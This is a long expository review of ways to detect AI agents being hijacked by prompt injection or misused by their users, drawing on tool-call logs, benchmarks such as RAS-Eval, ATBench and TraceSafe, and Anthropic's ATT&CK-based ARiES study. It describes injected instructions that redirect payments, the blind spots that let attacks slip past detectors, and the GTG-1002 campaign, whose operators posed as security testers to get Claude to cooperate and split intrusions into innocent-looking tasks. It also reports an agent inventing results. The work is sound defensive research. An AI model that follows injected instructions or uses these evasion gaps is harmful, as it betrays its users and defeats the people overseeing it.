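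Suppose a user asks an agent to read bills.txt and pay the electricity bill in it. One arrow runs from the request to the file reader, because the user supplied the file's name. Others run from the file reader to the payment tool, because the recipient and the amount came from the file. The arrows would connect these calls even if fifty others came between them, which solves one of the problems with a transition matrix.

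A detector can learn where the values in tool calls normally come from. If a recipient's account number usually comes from the user's request but now comes from an incoming email, it deserves attention. So does a value that has passed through two or more untrusted sources, such as when an email links to a web page that supplies the account number.

The first version of Agent-Sentry learns from both legitimate and attacked runs. It divides an agent's tools into those that retrieve information and those that act, such as by sending money or deleting an email, and it judges only the actions. For each action, it notes which retrievals came first, which actions preceded it and where the arguments came from. It then makes one of three decisions:

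- **Allow:** this pattern has occurred only in legitimate runs.
- **Block:** this pattern has occurred only in attacks.
- **Ambiguous:** this pattern has occurred in both, or has never occurred before. A language model then decides whether the action fits the user's request.

The payment from bills.txt could easily be ambiguous. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the file to pay a different account, the file's contents differ, but the agent makes the same calls as it would for a genuine bill and the graph has the same arrows.

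Sequeira and colleagues tested this version on 6,733 traces from four agents, which handled banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. All the attacks were prompt injections. Even after the system had learned from every trace, the patterns left 23% of office work cases, 27% of travel cases, 62% of banking cases and 70% of Slack cases for the language model to decide.

With the language model's help, the system allowed an average of 94.6% of legitimate traces and let 9.5% of attacks through, but it was tested on the same traces it had learned from. When it learned from only half of the traces and was tested on the whole set, it allowed 79.6% of legitimate traces. If it still allowed about 95% of the legitimate traces in the half it had learned from, it must have allowed only about 65% of those in the other half.

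A later version replaces the exact comparison with either a statistical model or a set of rules. The statistical model uses 17 features of each action, such as how many retrievals came before it and what share of its arguments came from untrusted sources. The rules combine the results of 11 simpler checks. A second layer keeps a list of values that normally come from a given source, and a language model reviews any actions that are still undecided. About 3% of actions reach the language model when the statistical model is used, compared with about 31% when the rules are used.

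On the main benchmark, the later version had a false positive rate of 3.6% with the statistical model and 10.7% with the rules. These results are more convincing than the first version's because Sequeira and colleagues kept reworded versions of the same task together, so that the system couldn't train on one and be tested on another.

They then tested the system, still trained on that benchmark, on a smaller one. The agents and tools were the same, but the users' requests left more for the agent to work out. Because of this difference, the system now allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs with the statistical model and 79.1% with the rules.

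Training the statistical model on part of the smaller benchmark didn't solve the problem. When trained on 80% of the data, it blocked 91% of attacks but allowed only 69% of legitimate runs. It allowed 36% of a shopping agent's legitimate runs, although that figure appears to come from only about a dozen runs.

Agent-Sentry also relies on more than the pattern of calls, because it searches text to draw the arrows in its graph. The first version looks for each argument in the user's request and in earlier responses. The later version also looks for text that resembles account numbers and email addresses. Tool names and times alone aren't enough to build the graph. Detectors limited to metadata have given weak results on agents' logs, as the next section explains.

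### From known agents to an open platform

TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both rely on a baseline of normal behaviour for an agent with a known purpose. Sequeira and colleagues limit their system to agents for specific uses, such as a bank's assistant, and exclude general-purpose ones. A baseline is much harder to define on an open platform, such as a programming agent or a model provider's API, where anyone can start any task.

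Some of the abnormal traces in Liu and colleagues' data involve misuse. In one type, the user asks the clinic agent to search the computer for sensitive files or to write a malicious script. These requests stand out because an assistant that refers patients to departments has little reason to do either. A programming agent routinely searches files and writes scripts, so the same calls would not stand out there.

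More data would not necessarily help a detector tell attacks from legitimate work. As the share of traces that the first version of Agent-Sentry learned from rose from 50% to 100%, the ambiguous share rose from 48% to 62% for banking and from 63% to 70% for Slack. Patterns that had seemed to belong only to attacks also turned up in legitimate runs. Each of these agents had only one job, and a platform with thousands of kinds of work would probably have far more overlap and fewer patterns that a detector could safely block.

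A more basic problem is that Agent-Sentry is designed to trust the user. This makes sense for hijacking, where the attacker is someone else and the user's request is a good standard for judging the agent's actions. In misuse the user is the attacker, so the request is the wrong standard. One of the later version's checks counts in an action's favour if every sensitive argument appears word for word in the user's request. In session B, the thief could satisfy this check by typing the outsider's address. The language model that reviews ambiguous cases would have the same difficulty, because emailing the customer records is exactly what the user asked for.

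The high rates of blocked attacks therefore measure protection against hijacking, and give little indication of how many misusers the system would catch. TraceAegis doesn't depend on the user's request in this way, but it can detect only misuse that departs from the agent's normal workflow.

A provider could recover the advantages of a narrow baseline by learning a separate one for each customer. Many businesses use an API to run a single agent for one job, and a sudden change in such an account could mean that someone has stolen it or that an employee is abusing it. This use of the method seems promising, but it would still need sessions that the provider can piece together and enough history to learn from. It would also do little to detect misuse in an account opened for that purpose, because the baseline would be learned from the misuse.

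The alternative is to learn what misuse looks like, as Mariconti and colleagues did for malware with MaMaDroid. This avoids having to describe all legitimate work, but it requires many examples of misuse. Mariconti and colleagues had more than 35,000 malicious apps to learn from, and there is no comparable public collection of traces from people misusing agents. Their detector also started to miss new malware within a year or two, and agents' tools are changing at least as fast as Android did. A provider using this approach would need a steady supply of confirmed cases, and someone would have to find the first ones by other means.

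## The view that the contents of calls must be read

A payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief can use the same tool at the same point in a session and differ only in a few digits of an account number. Many harmful calls resemble harmless ones this closely. A script can test a company's own server or break into someone else's, and a courier or a stalker can search for a home address. Classifying calls by function discards the text that distinguishes them. If most of the evidence of misuse is in that text, a detector that uses only the categories and their order will miss it, however well it models the order.

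Zavrak tested how much this text matters by giving a classifier either the metadata or the content of the same sessions.

### Turning a session into numbers

Zavrak represents a session as a graph with one point for each tool call. One kind of link joins consecutive calls. Another joins a call to a later one if the start of the first call's response, or one of its first few words, appears in the later call's arguments. This second rule will usually connect a call that looks up a file's name to the call that opens the file. It skips responses longer than 1,000 characters because long texts produce chance matches, so it would not connect a call that reads a 310-kilobyte customer table to the call that emails it.

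Each point has a list of numbers describing its call. In the metadata version, the list gives the tool the agent used, the length of the response, and a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from their text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but similar texts have unrelated hashes, so the hash doesn't indicate what the arguments mean.

The content version uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The arguments and the response each become 384 numbers, or 768 per call. The embeddings cover only the first 512 characters of each text, so a harmful line later in a long script has no effect on the result.

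The main classifier is GraphSAGE, a neural network that works on graphs. It updates the numbers for each call using those of the calls linked to it:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(f(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, {hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ : j ∈ N(i)}))

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of numbers for call i after l updates, N(i) is the set of calls linked to call i, f is a function the network learns in training, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn nonlinear relationships. After two updates, the numbers for a call also reflect calls up to two links away. The network then takes the average and maximum of each number across the session and uses them to score the session.

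### What the text added

The main test used RAS-Eval, the dataset of tampered tool calls. Zavrak also tried simpler classifiers that received the content of the calls without any links between them:

| Features | Classifier | Uses links between calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.640 |
| Content | GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Content | Plain neural network | No | 0.896 |
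| Content | Logistic regression | No | 0.917 |
| Content | XGBoost | No | 0.975 |

Switching from metadata to content raised GraphSAGE's score by 0.277. Removing the links barely lowered the score, and the best result came from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its input was only the average and maximum of the embeddings over the whole session, which don't record the order of the calls. It detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of benign ones. For these attacks, nearly all the useful evidence was in the wording of the calls rather than their arrangement.

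ATBench was much harder, with a best AUROC of 0.784, from a random forest (another method that combines decision trees). Zavrak attributes this to subtle attacks and short sessions, typically of two or three calls. The way the data were made probably matters too. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes building safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent, or the agent resists it or handles it correctly. The subject of a session is therefore little help in telling whether it is safe, and embeddings capture subject matter best.

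The results for different kinds of tampering are a bigger problem for the content view. In one run on RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both the input and the output of a tool, but only 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that altered the input alone. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the embedding. A detector of this kind could therefore have the outsider's address from the earlier example in its input and still miss the theft.

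### Testing on tasks the detector has not seen

The usual way to test a classifier is to divide the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. RAS-Eval has only 80 tasks, so each one appears in about 55 sessions on average, and a random division puts sessions from the same task on both sides. Zavrak compared this with a task-disjoint split, in which every session from a given task goes to the same side. The classifier here was GAT, a relative of GraphSAGE:

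| Features | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector based on metadata scores high when the data is split at random. According to Zavrak, this is because different tasks use different sets of tools, so the classifier learned to recognise each task and memorised what usually happened in it. The hash may also have helped, because if most harmless sessions for a calendar task contain the same arguments, they share a hash, and a session with a different hash stands out. This memorisation doesn't help with tasks that the classifier has never seen.

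The same thing can happen outside research. A provider that tests a detector on a random sample of last month's sessions will have the same customers, doing the same jobs, in both its training and test data. The detector may then do much worse than the test suggests on new customers, whose normal behavior the provider knows least about.

Task-disjoint figures are less certain because the test set holds only about 16 tasks. The metadata score of 0.640 had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, so the true value could be well above or below it. ATBench has no shared tasks to separate, so Zavrak divided it at random. Zavrak also randomly divided a pooled collection on which XGBoost reached 0.986. That collection includes 832 harmless sessions from a third source that contains no attacks, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the source.

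### Whether the result applies to misuse

A defender of the pattern view can reply that the result of the comparison was nearly decided in advance. By Zavrak's own account, the attacks in RAS-Eval mainly change arguments and responses and leave the choice of tools alone, so metadata could hardly reveal them. But someone who directs an agent to do harm can change the whole sequence of calls. A thief might have an agent list every table in a database, read them one by one, compress the results and upload them. This sequence may not resemble any ordinary session at that company.

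This reply is right about RAS-Eval. TraceAegis also gives it some support, since its structural check caught every unfamiliar sequence in the purchasing data without a language model. But someone misusing an agent can keep to familiar sequences, and on a platform where people do all kinds of work, an unfamiliar sequence is weak evidence of misuse. The reply shows that Zavrak's result can't settle whether detecting misuse requires reading the contents of calls, but it doesn't show that patterns would be enough.

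Zavrak's metadata test also used a weak version of the pattern view. It relied on the names of individual tools, which tie a classifier to particular tasks. Functional categories might have carried over better to new tasks. The test left out timing, and its graph linked calls without direction, so it didn't record whether the agent read a file before or after sending a message. XGBoost, which did so well with content, wasn't tested on the metadata. A fairer test would give XGBoost counts and ordered transitions of functional categories, from sessions in which some users had harmful aims. ATBench contains some such sessions, but the reported metadata results all come from RAS-Eval.

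The content scores are also open to doubt. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones came from eight. A classifier that learned to recognise glm-4-flash's writing style would score well without detecting any attack. Zavrak checked for this and found that metadata could not identify the model, but the check left out the content, where a writing style would show. There were too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to repeat the test with that model alone.

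Both datasets are benchmarks, and Li and colleagues generated every ATBench trace with a language model. Reviewers rated a sample 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but the researchers warn against assuming that deployed agents produce the same mix of cases. RAS-Eval has since changed. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 200 normal and 800 attack tasks, so newer RAS-Eval scores may not be comparable with these.

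Zavrak tried to reduce the need for labelled attacks by training a network on benign sessions alone, then fine-tuning it on labelled ones. With 10% of the labels, this did worse on RAS-Eval than ordinary training on the same labels, with an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.800.

### Language models as readers

An operator can have a language model read the whole trace and answer a question about it, instead of computing embeddings. The model needs no labelled examples, and it can follow an argument's value from one call to the next. It might detect, for instance, that an email address belongs to a different company from the one named in the customer table.

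*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 guard models, which are trained specifically to recognise unsafe text. The researchers took harmless traces in which an agent had completed its task, edited one step of each to insert one of twelve risks, and cut the trace off at that step. They made the edits mostly with ordinary code so that they knew exactly what had changed. The final set has 90 traces for each risk.

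Five of the risks concern security. An attacker's instructions appear in a tool's description or response, or the agent passes personal details, an access key or internal data to a tool that doesn't need them. The other seven are mismatches between a call and its tool, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, an argument nobody asked for, or the use of an outdated version of a payment tool.

The researchers asked each model about the traces in four ways. Balanced accuracy averages the share of risky traces and the share of harmless traces that a model classifies correctly, so a model that flags everything scores 50%.

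| Question | Best balanced accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe? | 59% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Safe or unsafe, with the risks defined? | 63% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Harmless, or which of four groups of risk? | 84% | Qwen3-14B |
| Harmless, or which of twelve risks? | 60% | Qwen3-14B |

Most general-purpose models flagged far too many harmless traces. When asked only whether a trace was safe, GPT-5 mini flagged 83% of the harmless ones. Guard models tended to miss risky traces instead. Llama Guard 3 passed almost all the harmless traces but caught fewer than 7% of the risky ones in ten of the twelve categories.

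The wording of the question greatly affected some models' results. Qwen3-14B flagged 86% of harmless traces when asked to choose between safe and unsafe, but only 16% when it could choose among four risk groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed categories help a model find what is wrong. However, the large gains were mostly in the Qwen3 family, and gpt-oss-120b did worse with four options than with two, so an operator would have to test the wording again for each new model.

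### Errors in reading structure and errors in judging harm

Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a format that nests named fields inside one another. To notice that a call contains an argument its tool doesn't accept, a model has to find the tool's definition, perhaps thousands of characters earlier, and compare the two field by field, which is a different skill from knowing that an action such as theft is wrong.

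Chen and colleagues' figures separate the two kinds of error. When gpt-oss-120b was asked whether traces were safe, without being given definitions, it caught an average of 83% across the five security risks but only 31% across the seven faults in how calls fitted their tools. Most of its misses were therefore structural mismatches, although it also flagged 35% of the harmless traces. An ordinary program can find some of these mismatches more reliably than a language model and with less computation. Li and colleagues used simple rules to check that tool names existed and required arguments were present when they filtered their own data.

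Across models, the scores correlated with performance on a test of checking text against structured data (0.80) and on a coding test (0.63), but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is parsing structured data and that safety training matters less.

That conclusion is open to the same objection as Zavrak's. Seven of the twelve risks are faults of structure, so skill with structure is bound to predict the score. Resisting a jailbreak also tests a model's own conduct, which may have little to do with spotting bad conduct in someone else's log. More importantly for misuse, none of the twelve risks involves a user with a harmful aim. If a dishonest employee asked an agent to email the customer table, the resulting calls would fit their tools perfectly.

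### A test that includes harmful users

Li and colleagues included malicious users in ATBench, along with attacks through tools and web pages and an agent's own mistakes. They asked models to judge all 1,000 traces. The false positive rates below follow from their figures for precision and recall:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 74% | 23% |
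| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 18% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, a guard model trained on traces | 89% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | Under 1% |

Zavrak's random forest had a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 21% on its part of the same data. Gemini-3-Flash did better on both measures without training on this data, but the gap is surprisingly small given how much more computing it needs. The comparison is rough because the language models were also given the user's requests and the agent's reasoning, while the forest was not. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

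Seeing the user's request probably helps a great deal in detecting misuse. Li and colleagues also asked the models where the risk in each unsafe trace came from. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the source in 74% of the traces with a malicious user, but almost never when the cause was a malicious tool. Models that were unsure tended to fall back on familiar answers, including blaming the user, so the 74% may overstate its ability. Still, embeddings of arguments and responses alone did poorly on jailbreaks, and the contrast suggests that a reader needs some information from the conversation, which a gateway does not log.

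ATBench's labels also differ slightly from what a provider would need to detect misuse. ATBench labels a trace as safe if a user demanded something harmful and the agent refused, but the refused request is still evidence about the account. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that predicts, in order, whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to a third party's attack, and whether the call is safe. The first two predictions correspond to misuse and hijacking, and an operator could record a harmful request even if it led to no harmful action.

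Training can greatly reduce the false alarms. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 traces from an agent called OpenClaw and labelled faults such as ignoring an error or saving changes while the instructions were still unclear. About 15% of the test traces had a fault, but models without special training flagged 42% to 50%. After training on labelled traces, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, flagged 18% of the test traces, including 81% of the faulty ones, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. These faults are closer to overreach than to misuse, and an operator would need thousands of labelled misuse cases to try the same training for misuse.

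Even when an alert is correct, a reviewer may often have to read the whole trace to find out what it was about. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on traces that averaged 24 steps and contained an agent's own dangerous mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for deciding whether a trace was risky, but 36 for identifying the risky steps and the type of mistake, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct.

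### Costs in computing and privacy

Using embeddings is the way to use content that takes less computation. The embedding model is small, and an operator can store each call's embedding and reuse it when the same call recurs. Zavrak designed the system to audit sessions after they finish, so its speed matters little, but it can't stop a theft in progress.

A language model has to process the full text of each trace. An ATBench trace averages about 3,950 tokens, so a provider with a million such sessions a day would need a model to process nearly 4 billion tokens. The provider could save money by sending only suspicious sessions to the model, but the model would then miss any attack that the first selection left out. If that selection relies on metadata that separates attacks as poorly as it did in RAS-Eval, it will leave out many of them.

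Even reading every call in full can miss what a script does once the agent has started it. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a script named audit.py secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes it, leaving no sign of the folder in the log. They also cite earlier findings that a language model's verdict can change when someone merely rewords or reformats the material.

A detector that reads content must have access to the customer records, medical details and passwords that pass through legitimate sessions, so the loss of privacy mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Zavrak accepts that where rules forbid inspecting content, metadata may be the only option, despite its much lower score.

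An operator could store embeddings and delete the text, but this gives only partial protection, because anyone with the embeddings and the same embedding model could guess a text, embed it and check for a match. A company can avoid sending its logs to an outside provider by running a small model on its own computers. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained and ran theirs on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and Qwen3-14B, the best model in one of the TraceSafe tests, can also be downloaded. A local model would still have to read everyone's sessions to find the few that involve misuse.

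## The view that categories should name attack techniques and follow the account

A model that reads a whole session can still miss an attack if no single session contains enough of it. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign whose operators had divided their attacks into small technical jobs and given them to separate agents. The jobs included scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each job looked legitimate on its own.

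Detecting this kind of misuse may require different categories and evidence from a longer period. An analyst can label each step with the attack technique it resembles, rather than as Read or Send, and judge the account by all the labels in its history. A network scan in March, a password test in April and a login to a stranger's server in May might each pass as security work, but together they look like a break-in.

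A model provider is well placed to do this, because it knows which account made each call even when it can't join the calls into sessions. Techniques also tend to outlast other clues. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an article by an engineer at the security-data company Cribl, makes this point with David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" from 2013. An attacker can easily alter a malicious file or switch internet addresses, but finding a new way to reach the same goal is much harder.

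A catalogue of known techniques should also cover most of what attackers do. TechTarget reports that when Verizon and Anthropic studied attackers' use of AI, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

### What ATT&CK's labels describe

ATT&CK has two main levels. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at some stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques also have sub-techniques, and each entry has an ID number. Two examples:

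- **Account Discovery (T1087)** belongs to the discovery tactic, which covers learning about a system after getting into it. The attacker lists the user accounts to find ones worth taking over. In the 2025 campaign, according to MITRE, the agent queried tables of database users to identify accounts with high privileges.
- **Remote Services (T1021)** belongs to the lateral movement tactic, which covers getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The attacker logs in to the next machine through an ordinary remote-access service. If the service is SSH, which administrators use every day, the sub-technique is T1021.004.

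The theft in session B, from the earlier example, could have these labels:

| Step | Functional category | Possible ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer records | Read | Data from Information Repositories: Databases |
| Compress them | Transform | Archive Collected Data |
| Save the compressed file | Write | Data Staged: Local Data Staging |
| Send it to an outsider | Send | Exfiltration Over Web Service |

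The technique labels describe a theft, whereas the functional categories could describe almost any office task. But an analyst can apply the technique labels only after working out what the steps were for, which is much of the judgement that a detector is supposed to make. For example, an analyst would not call the last step of session A exfiltration, because the recipient was the manager.

Making that judgement usually requires reading the contents of the calls. As the TechRadar article points out, account discovery and remote services are also part of legitimate administration. ATT&CK labels are therefore better used to organise what a reader finds in the contents than to replace reading them.

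ATT&CK is also limited to attacks on computer systems. A provider would need another catalogue to describe the steps a stalker takes when using a browser agent to follow someone's movements.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by three Anthropic employees, is the largest published attempt to apply ATT&CK to the misuse of AI. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to identify the techniques.

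For each account, they summarized the observed activity, extracted the attack methods from the summary, and matched these to entries in ATT&CK, rather than labeling raw tool calls. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The 482 must include sub-techniques, because the main part of ATT&CK has fewer than 250 techniques.

Working from summaries makes sense for studying how criminals use AI, but it doesn't show whether a program could assign the same labels to a live log. Guru and colleagues also don't report how often two people would choose the same technique for the same activity. Stein's experts often disagreed with eleven types of tool to choose from, and an analyst using ATT&CK has hundreds of entries.

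The summaries probably also leave out how many times an account used each technique. There were about 16.7 observations per account (13,873 / 832), and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, each observation seems to record only that an account used a technique, regardless of how many times. If so, someone who scanned one server would add as much to the data as someone who scanned ten thousand.

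Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks:

| Technique or tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | About 55% |
| Lateral movement (any technique) | 6.5% |

Technique labels can help detect malware development in a way that functional categories can't. An agent that develops malware mostly writes and edits files, as it would for any other program, so a detector that uses only functional categories has no basis for flagging it.

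ATT&CK's labels can change between versions. Guru and colleagues used version 18 and found defence evasion, the most common tactic, in 84.4% of the accounts. Version 19 split that tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026). A provider that follows accounts for years will have to relabel old activity or accept a break in its records.

### How ARiES scores an account

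Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three signals:

ARiES = T + V + I

- **Threat (T, 0 to 35 points)** covers how clear the person's harmful intent is, their technical skill, their attempts to avoid detection, and any intelligence about them from elsewhere. Claude grades the technical skill from the account's prompts and tool use.
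- **Vulnerability (V, 0 to 35 points)** covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface is. The API and programming agents such as Claude Code get the most points for interface, because they can automate actions.
- **Impact (I, 0 to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and for that purpose multiplying can hide too much, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. In one of their two examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a programming agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread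 by itself. The score is zero because the user had no harmful intent, even though the exploit is dangerous. In the other, someone deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim, so a zero for impact would make the score zero despite the evidence of intent.

With invented scores of T = 0, V = 30 and I = 15, the accidental exploit would get 45 points if the scores were added and zero if they were multiplied. The average in the study was 46.8, so someone with no harmful intent could score about as high as a typical banned account. The researchers accept that ARiES measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. It doesn't measure misuse either, since the inexperienced user never meant the agent to do harm. A provider that used ARiES to decide on bans would need to check intent separately.

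### What went with a high score

The number of techniques a person used was only weakly correlated with their risk score (r = 0.27) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in it (r² ≈ 0.07). The number also varied little with skill. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). An AI model can supply methods that its user doesn't know.

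The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Five techniques were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts: using remote services, logging in with valid local accounts, stealing passwords stored by an operating system, archiving collected data, and installing web shells (hidden programs for controlling a web server). Attackers use most of these after breaking in. Common methods such as spearphishing (sending deceptive messages to chosen targets) were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

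This finding is partly circular. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the highest risk weight to lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and web shells. An account that used lateral movement could therefore score higher even if its owner was no more dangerous than anyone else. They don't publish the weights, so it is unclear how much of the 9.6-point gap comes from the weighting.

They did deal with the same problem for technical skill by removing it from the score, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. They could also have removed the technique weights, or compared the accounts on something outside the score, such as whether the person had actually broken into a network. Until someone runs one of these checks, the result is suggestive at best.

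Even without the circularity, the result would be about ranking attackers, not finding them. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, and the study includes no legitimate accounts, so it can't give a false positive rate. A system administrator who logs in to servers and lists their users might get the same labels as a high-risk attacker. The study also can't give the recall of Anthropic's detectors, because it excludes the accounts they missed. A rule that flagged every account with lateral movement would have caught 6.5% of these banned accounts, but nobody knows how many legitimate customers it would also have flagged.

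Lateral movement may also become a weaker marker. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Account discovery became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. They say better detection may explain some of the rise in risk scores, but they also think less skilled attackers are starting to use AI inside the networks they have broken into. If this continues, the techniques that now distinguish the highest-risk accounts will become common among attackers.

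### GTG-1002

Anthropic attributes the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive testing, to get it to cooperate.

They ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing, with ordinary open-source testing tools connected through MCP. In one intrusion, the agent found a flaw in a public web server that let it pass commands into the internal network. It collected keys and access tokens there, used them to log in to other systems, and compressed tens of thousands of records. Each step used the result of the previous one, and the framework kept track of the attack across sessions on different days.

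People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and directed the final download. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but outsiders can't easily verify this because Anthropic's report includes no logs or technical indicators from the attack. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests per second, which no person could type. The agent also sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

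GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100, but its ATT&CK profile of 30 techniques across 13 tactics was similar to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 differed in its orchestration, meaning that an agent chained the steps together and decided what to do next.

This is a plausible explanation of why the campaign was dangerous, but the score is poor evidence for it. GTG-1002 clearly intended harm, tried to hide what it was doing, used a high-scoring interface and had real victims. These facts alone would put it near the top on all three signals. Finding out what orchestration adds would require comparing accounts that chained the steps with accounts that did not, where both had similar intent, interfaces and victims.

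GTG-1002 also shows how much the labels depend on who assigns them. MITRE separately mapped the campaign from public reports, listing 26 entries. Guru and colleagues name three of the techniques they found: logging in to other machines over SSH, exploiting remote services and archiving collected data. None of these is on MITRE's list, which has no lateral movement techniques even though MITRE's description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. MITRE filed the use of stolen passwords on internal systems under Valid Accounts instead. A detector that relied on MITRE's labels would therefore miss lateral movement, the strongest marker of high risk, in the most serious case in the data.

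### What a table of technique frequencies leaves out

A table of technique frequencies lists which techniques an account used, and perhaps how often. Two invented accounts could have the same table and still be very different:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques used | Five, from scanning to exfiltration | The same five |
| Time from first to last | Five months | Forty minutes |
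| Who starts each step | A person | The agent |
| Where each step gets its inputs | The person types them | From the response to the previous call |

The first account might belong to someone who asks for help with one method after another but never attacks anyone. The second looks like an intrusion in progress. A detector that counts techniques can't distinguish the two accounts, for the same reason that one counting functional categories can't distinguish sessions A, B and C.

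A full tool-call log contains most of the missing facts, and a provenance graph like Sequeira and colleagues' could connect them. If a key appears in one response and then, a few seconds later, in the arguments of a login to another machine, the agent has probably chained the two steps. A summary of the account may omit this detail.

The TechRadar article argues for detecting such sequences. When account discovery, stolen passwords, movement to another system and data collection follow one another within a short time, they mean something different from the same steps spread over several days of routine work. This approach combines technique labels with the order and timing that the pattern view relies on. It seems better than using either alone, though the article offers no test of it.

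ATT&CK had no ID for this kind of orchestration when Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026. Its entries on AI mostly describe other activities, such as using a chatbot to research targets (*Query Public AI Services*) or obtaining access to an AI model. These two entries record that an attacker used AI but don't describe how an agent connected the steps. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

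A new ID would help analysts share what they find, but it wouldn't solve the detection problem. Chaining depends on how several steps connect, so an analyst can't recognise it by labelling one step at a time.

### Detecting orchestration

Anthropic says it is responding by looking for orchestration directly. Guru and colleagues write that the company is developing signals for multistep autonomous execution, for an AI's own decisions about where to go next in a network, and for operations that use tools through MCP and similar interfaces. It is also expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high ARiES scores. Its most capable models now block some prohibited requests immediately, and security professionals can apply for verified access to do riskier work. Anthropic hasn't published recall or false positive rates for the new signals.

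Those rates matter because agents are built to chain steps without human help. A programming agent that reads an error message, searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests is also carrying out multistep autonomous execution. Orchestration can be evidence of misuse only in combination with something else, such as the techniques involved or a target whose owner hasn't agreed to a test.

Speed is the easiest sign of orchestration to measure. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises organisations to look for high-volume bursts of activity. The advice is for defending networks, but a provider can also measure bursts of tool calls from metadata. Google's threat researchers, whose November findings appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*,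 think attackers are currently giving up stealth for speed and will become stealthier. An agent can easily wait an hour between calls, so a detector that depends on bursts may not work for long.

Orchestration, like lateral movement, may become common among attackers and stop distinguishing the few most dangerous accounts. GTG-1002 built its own framework, but ready-made ones such as ARTEX and PentAGI now manage groups of agents through the stages of an attack, from scanning to lateral movement. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets when they published their third-quarter findings. By November they expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

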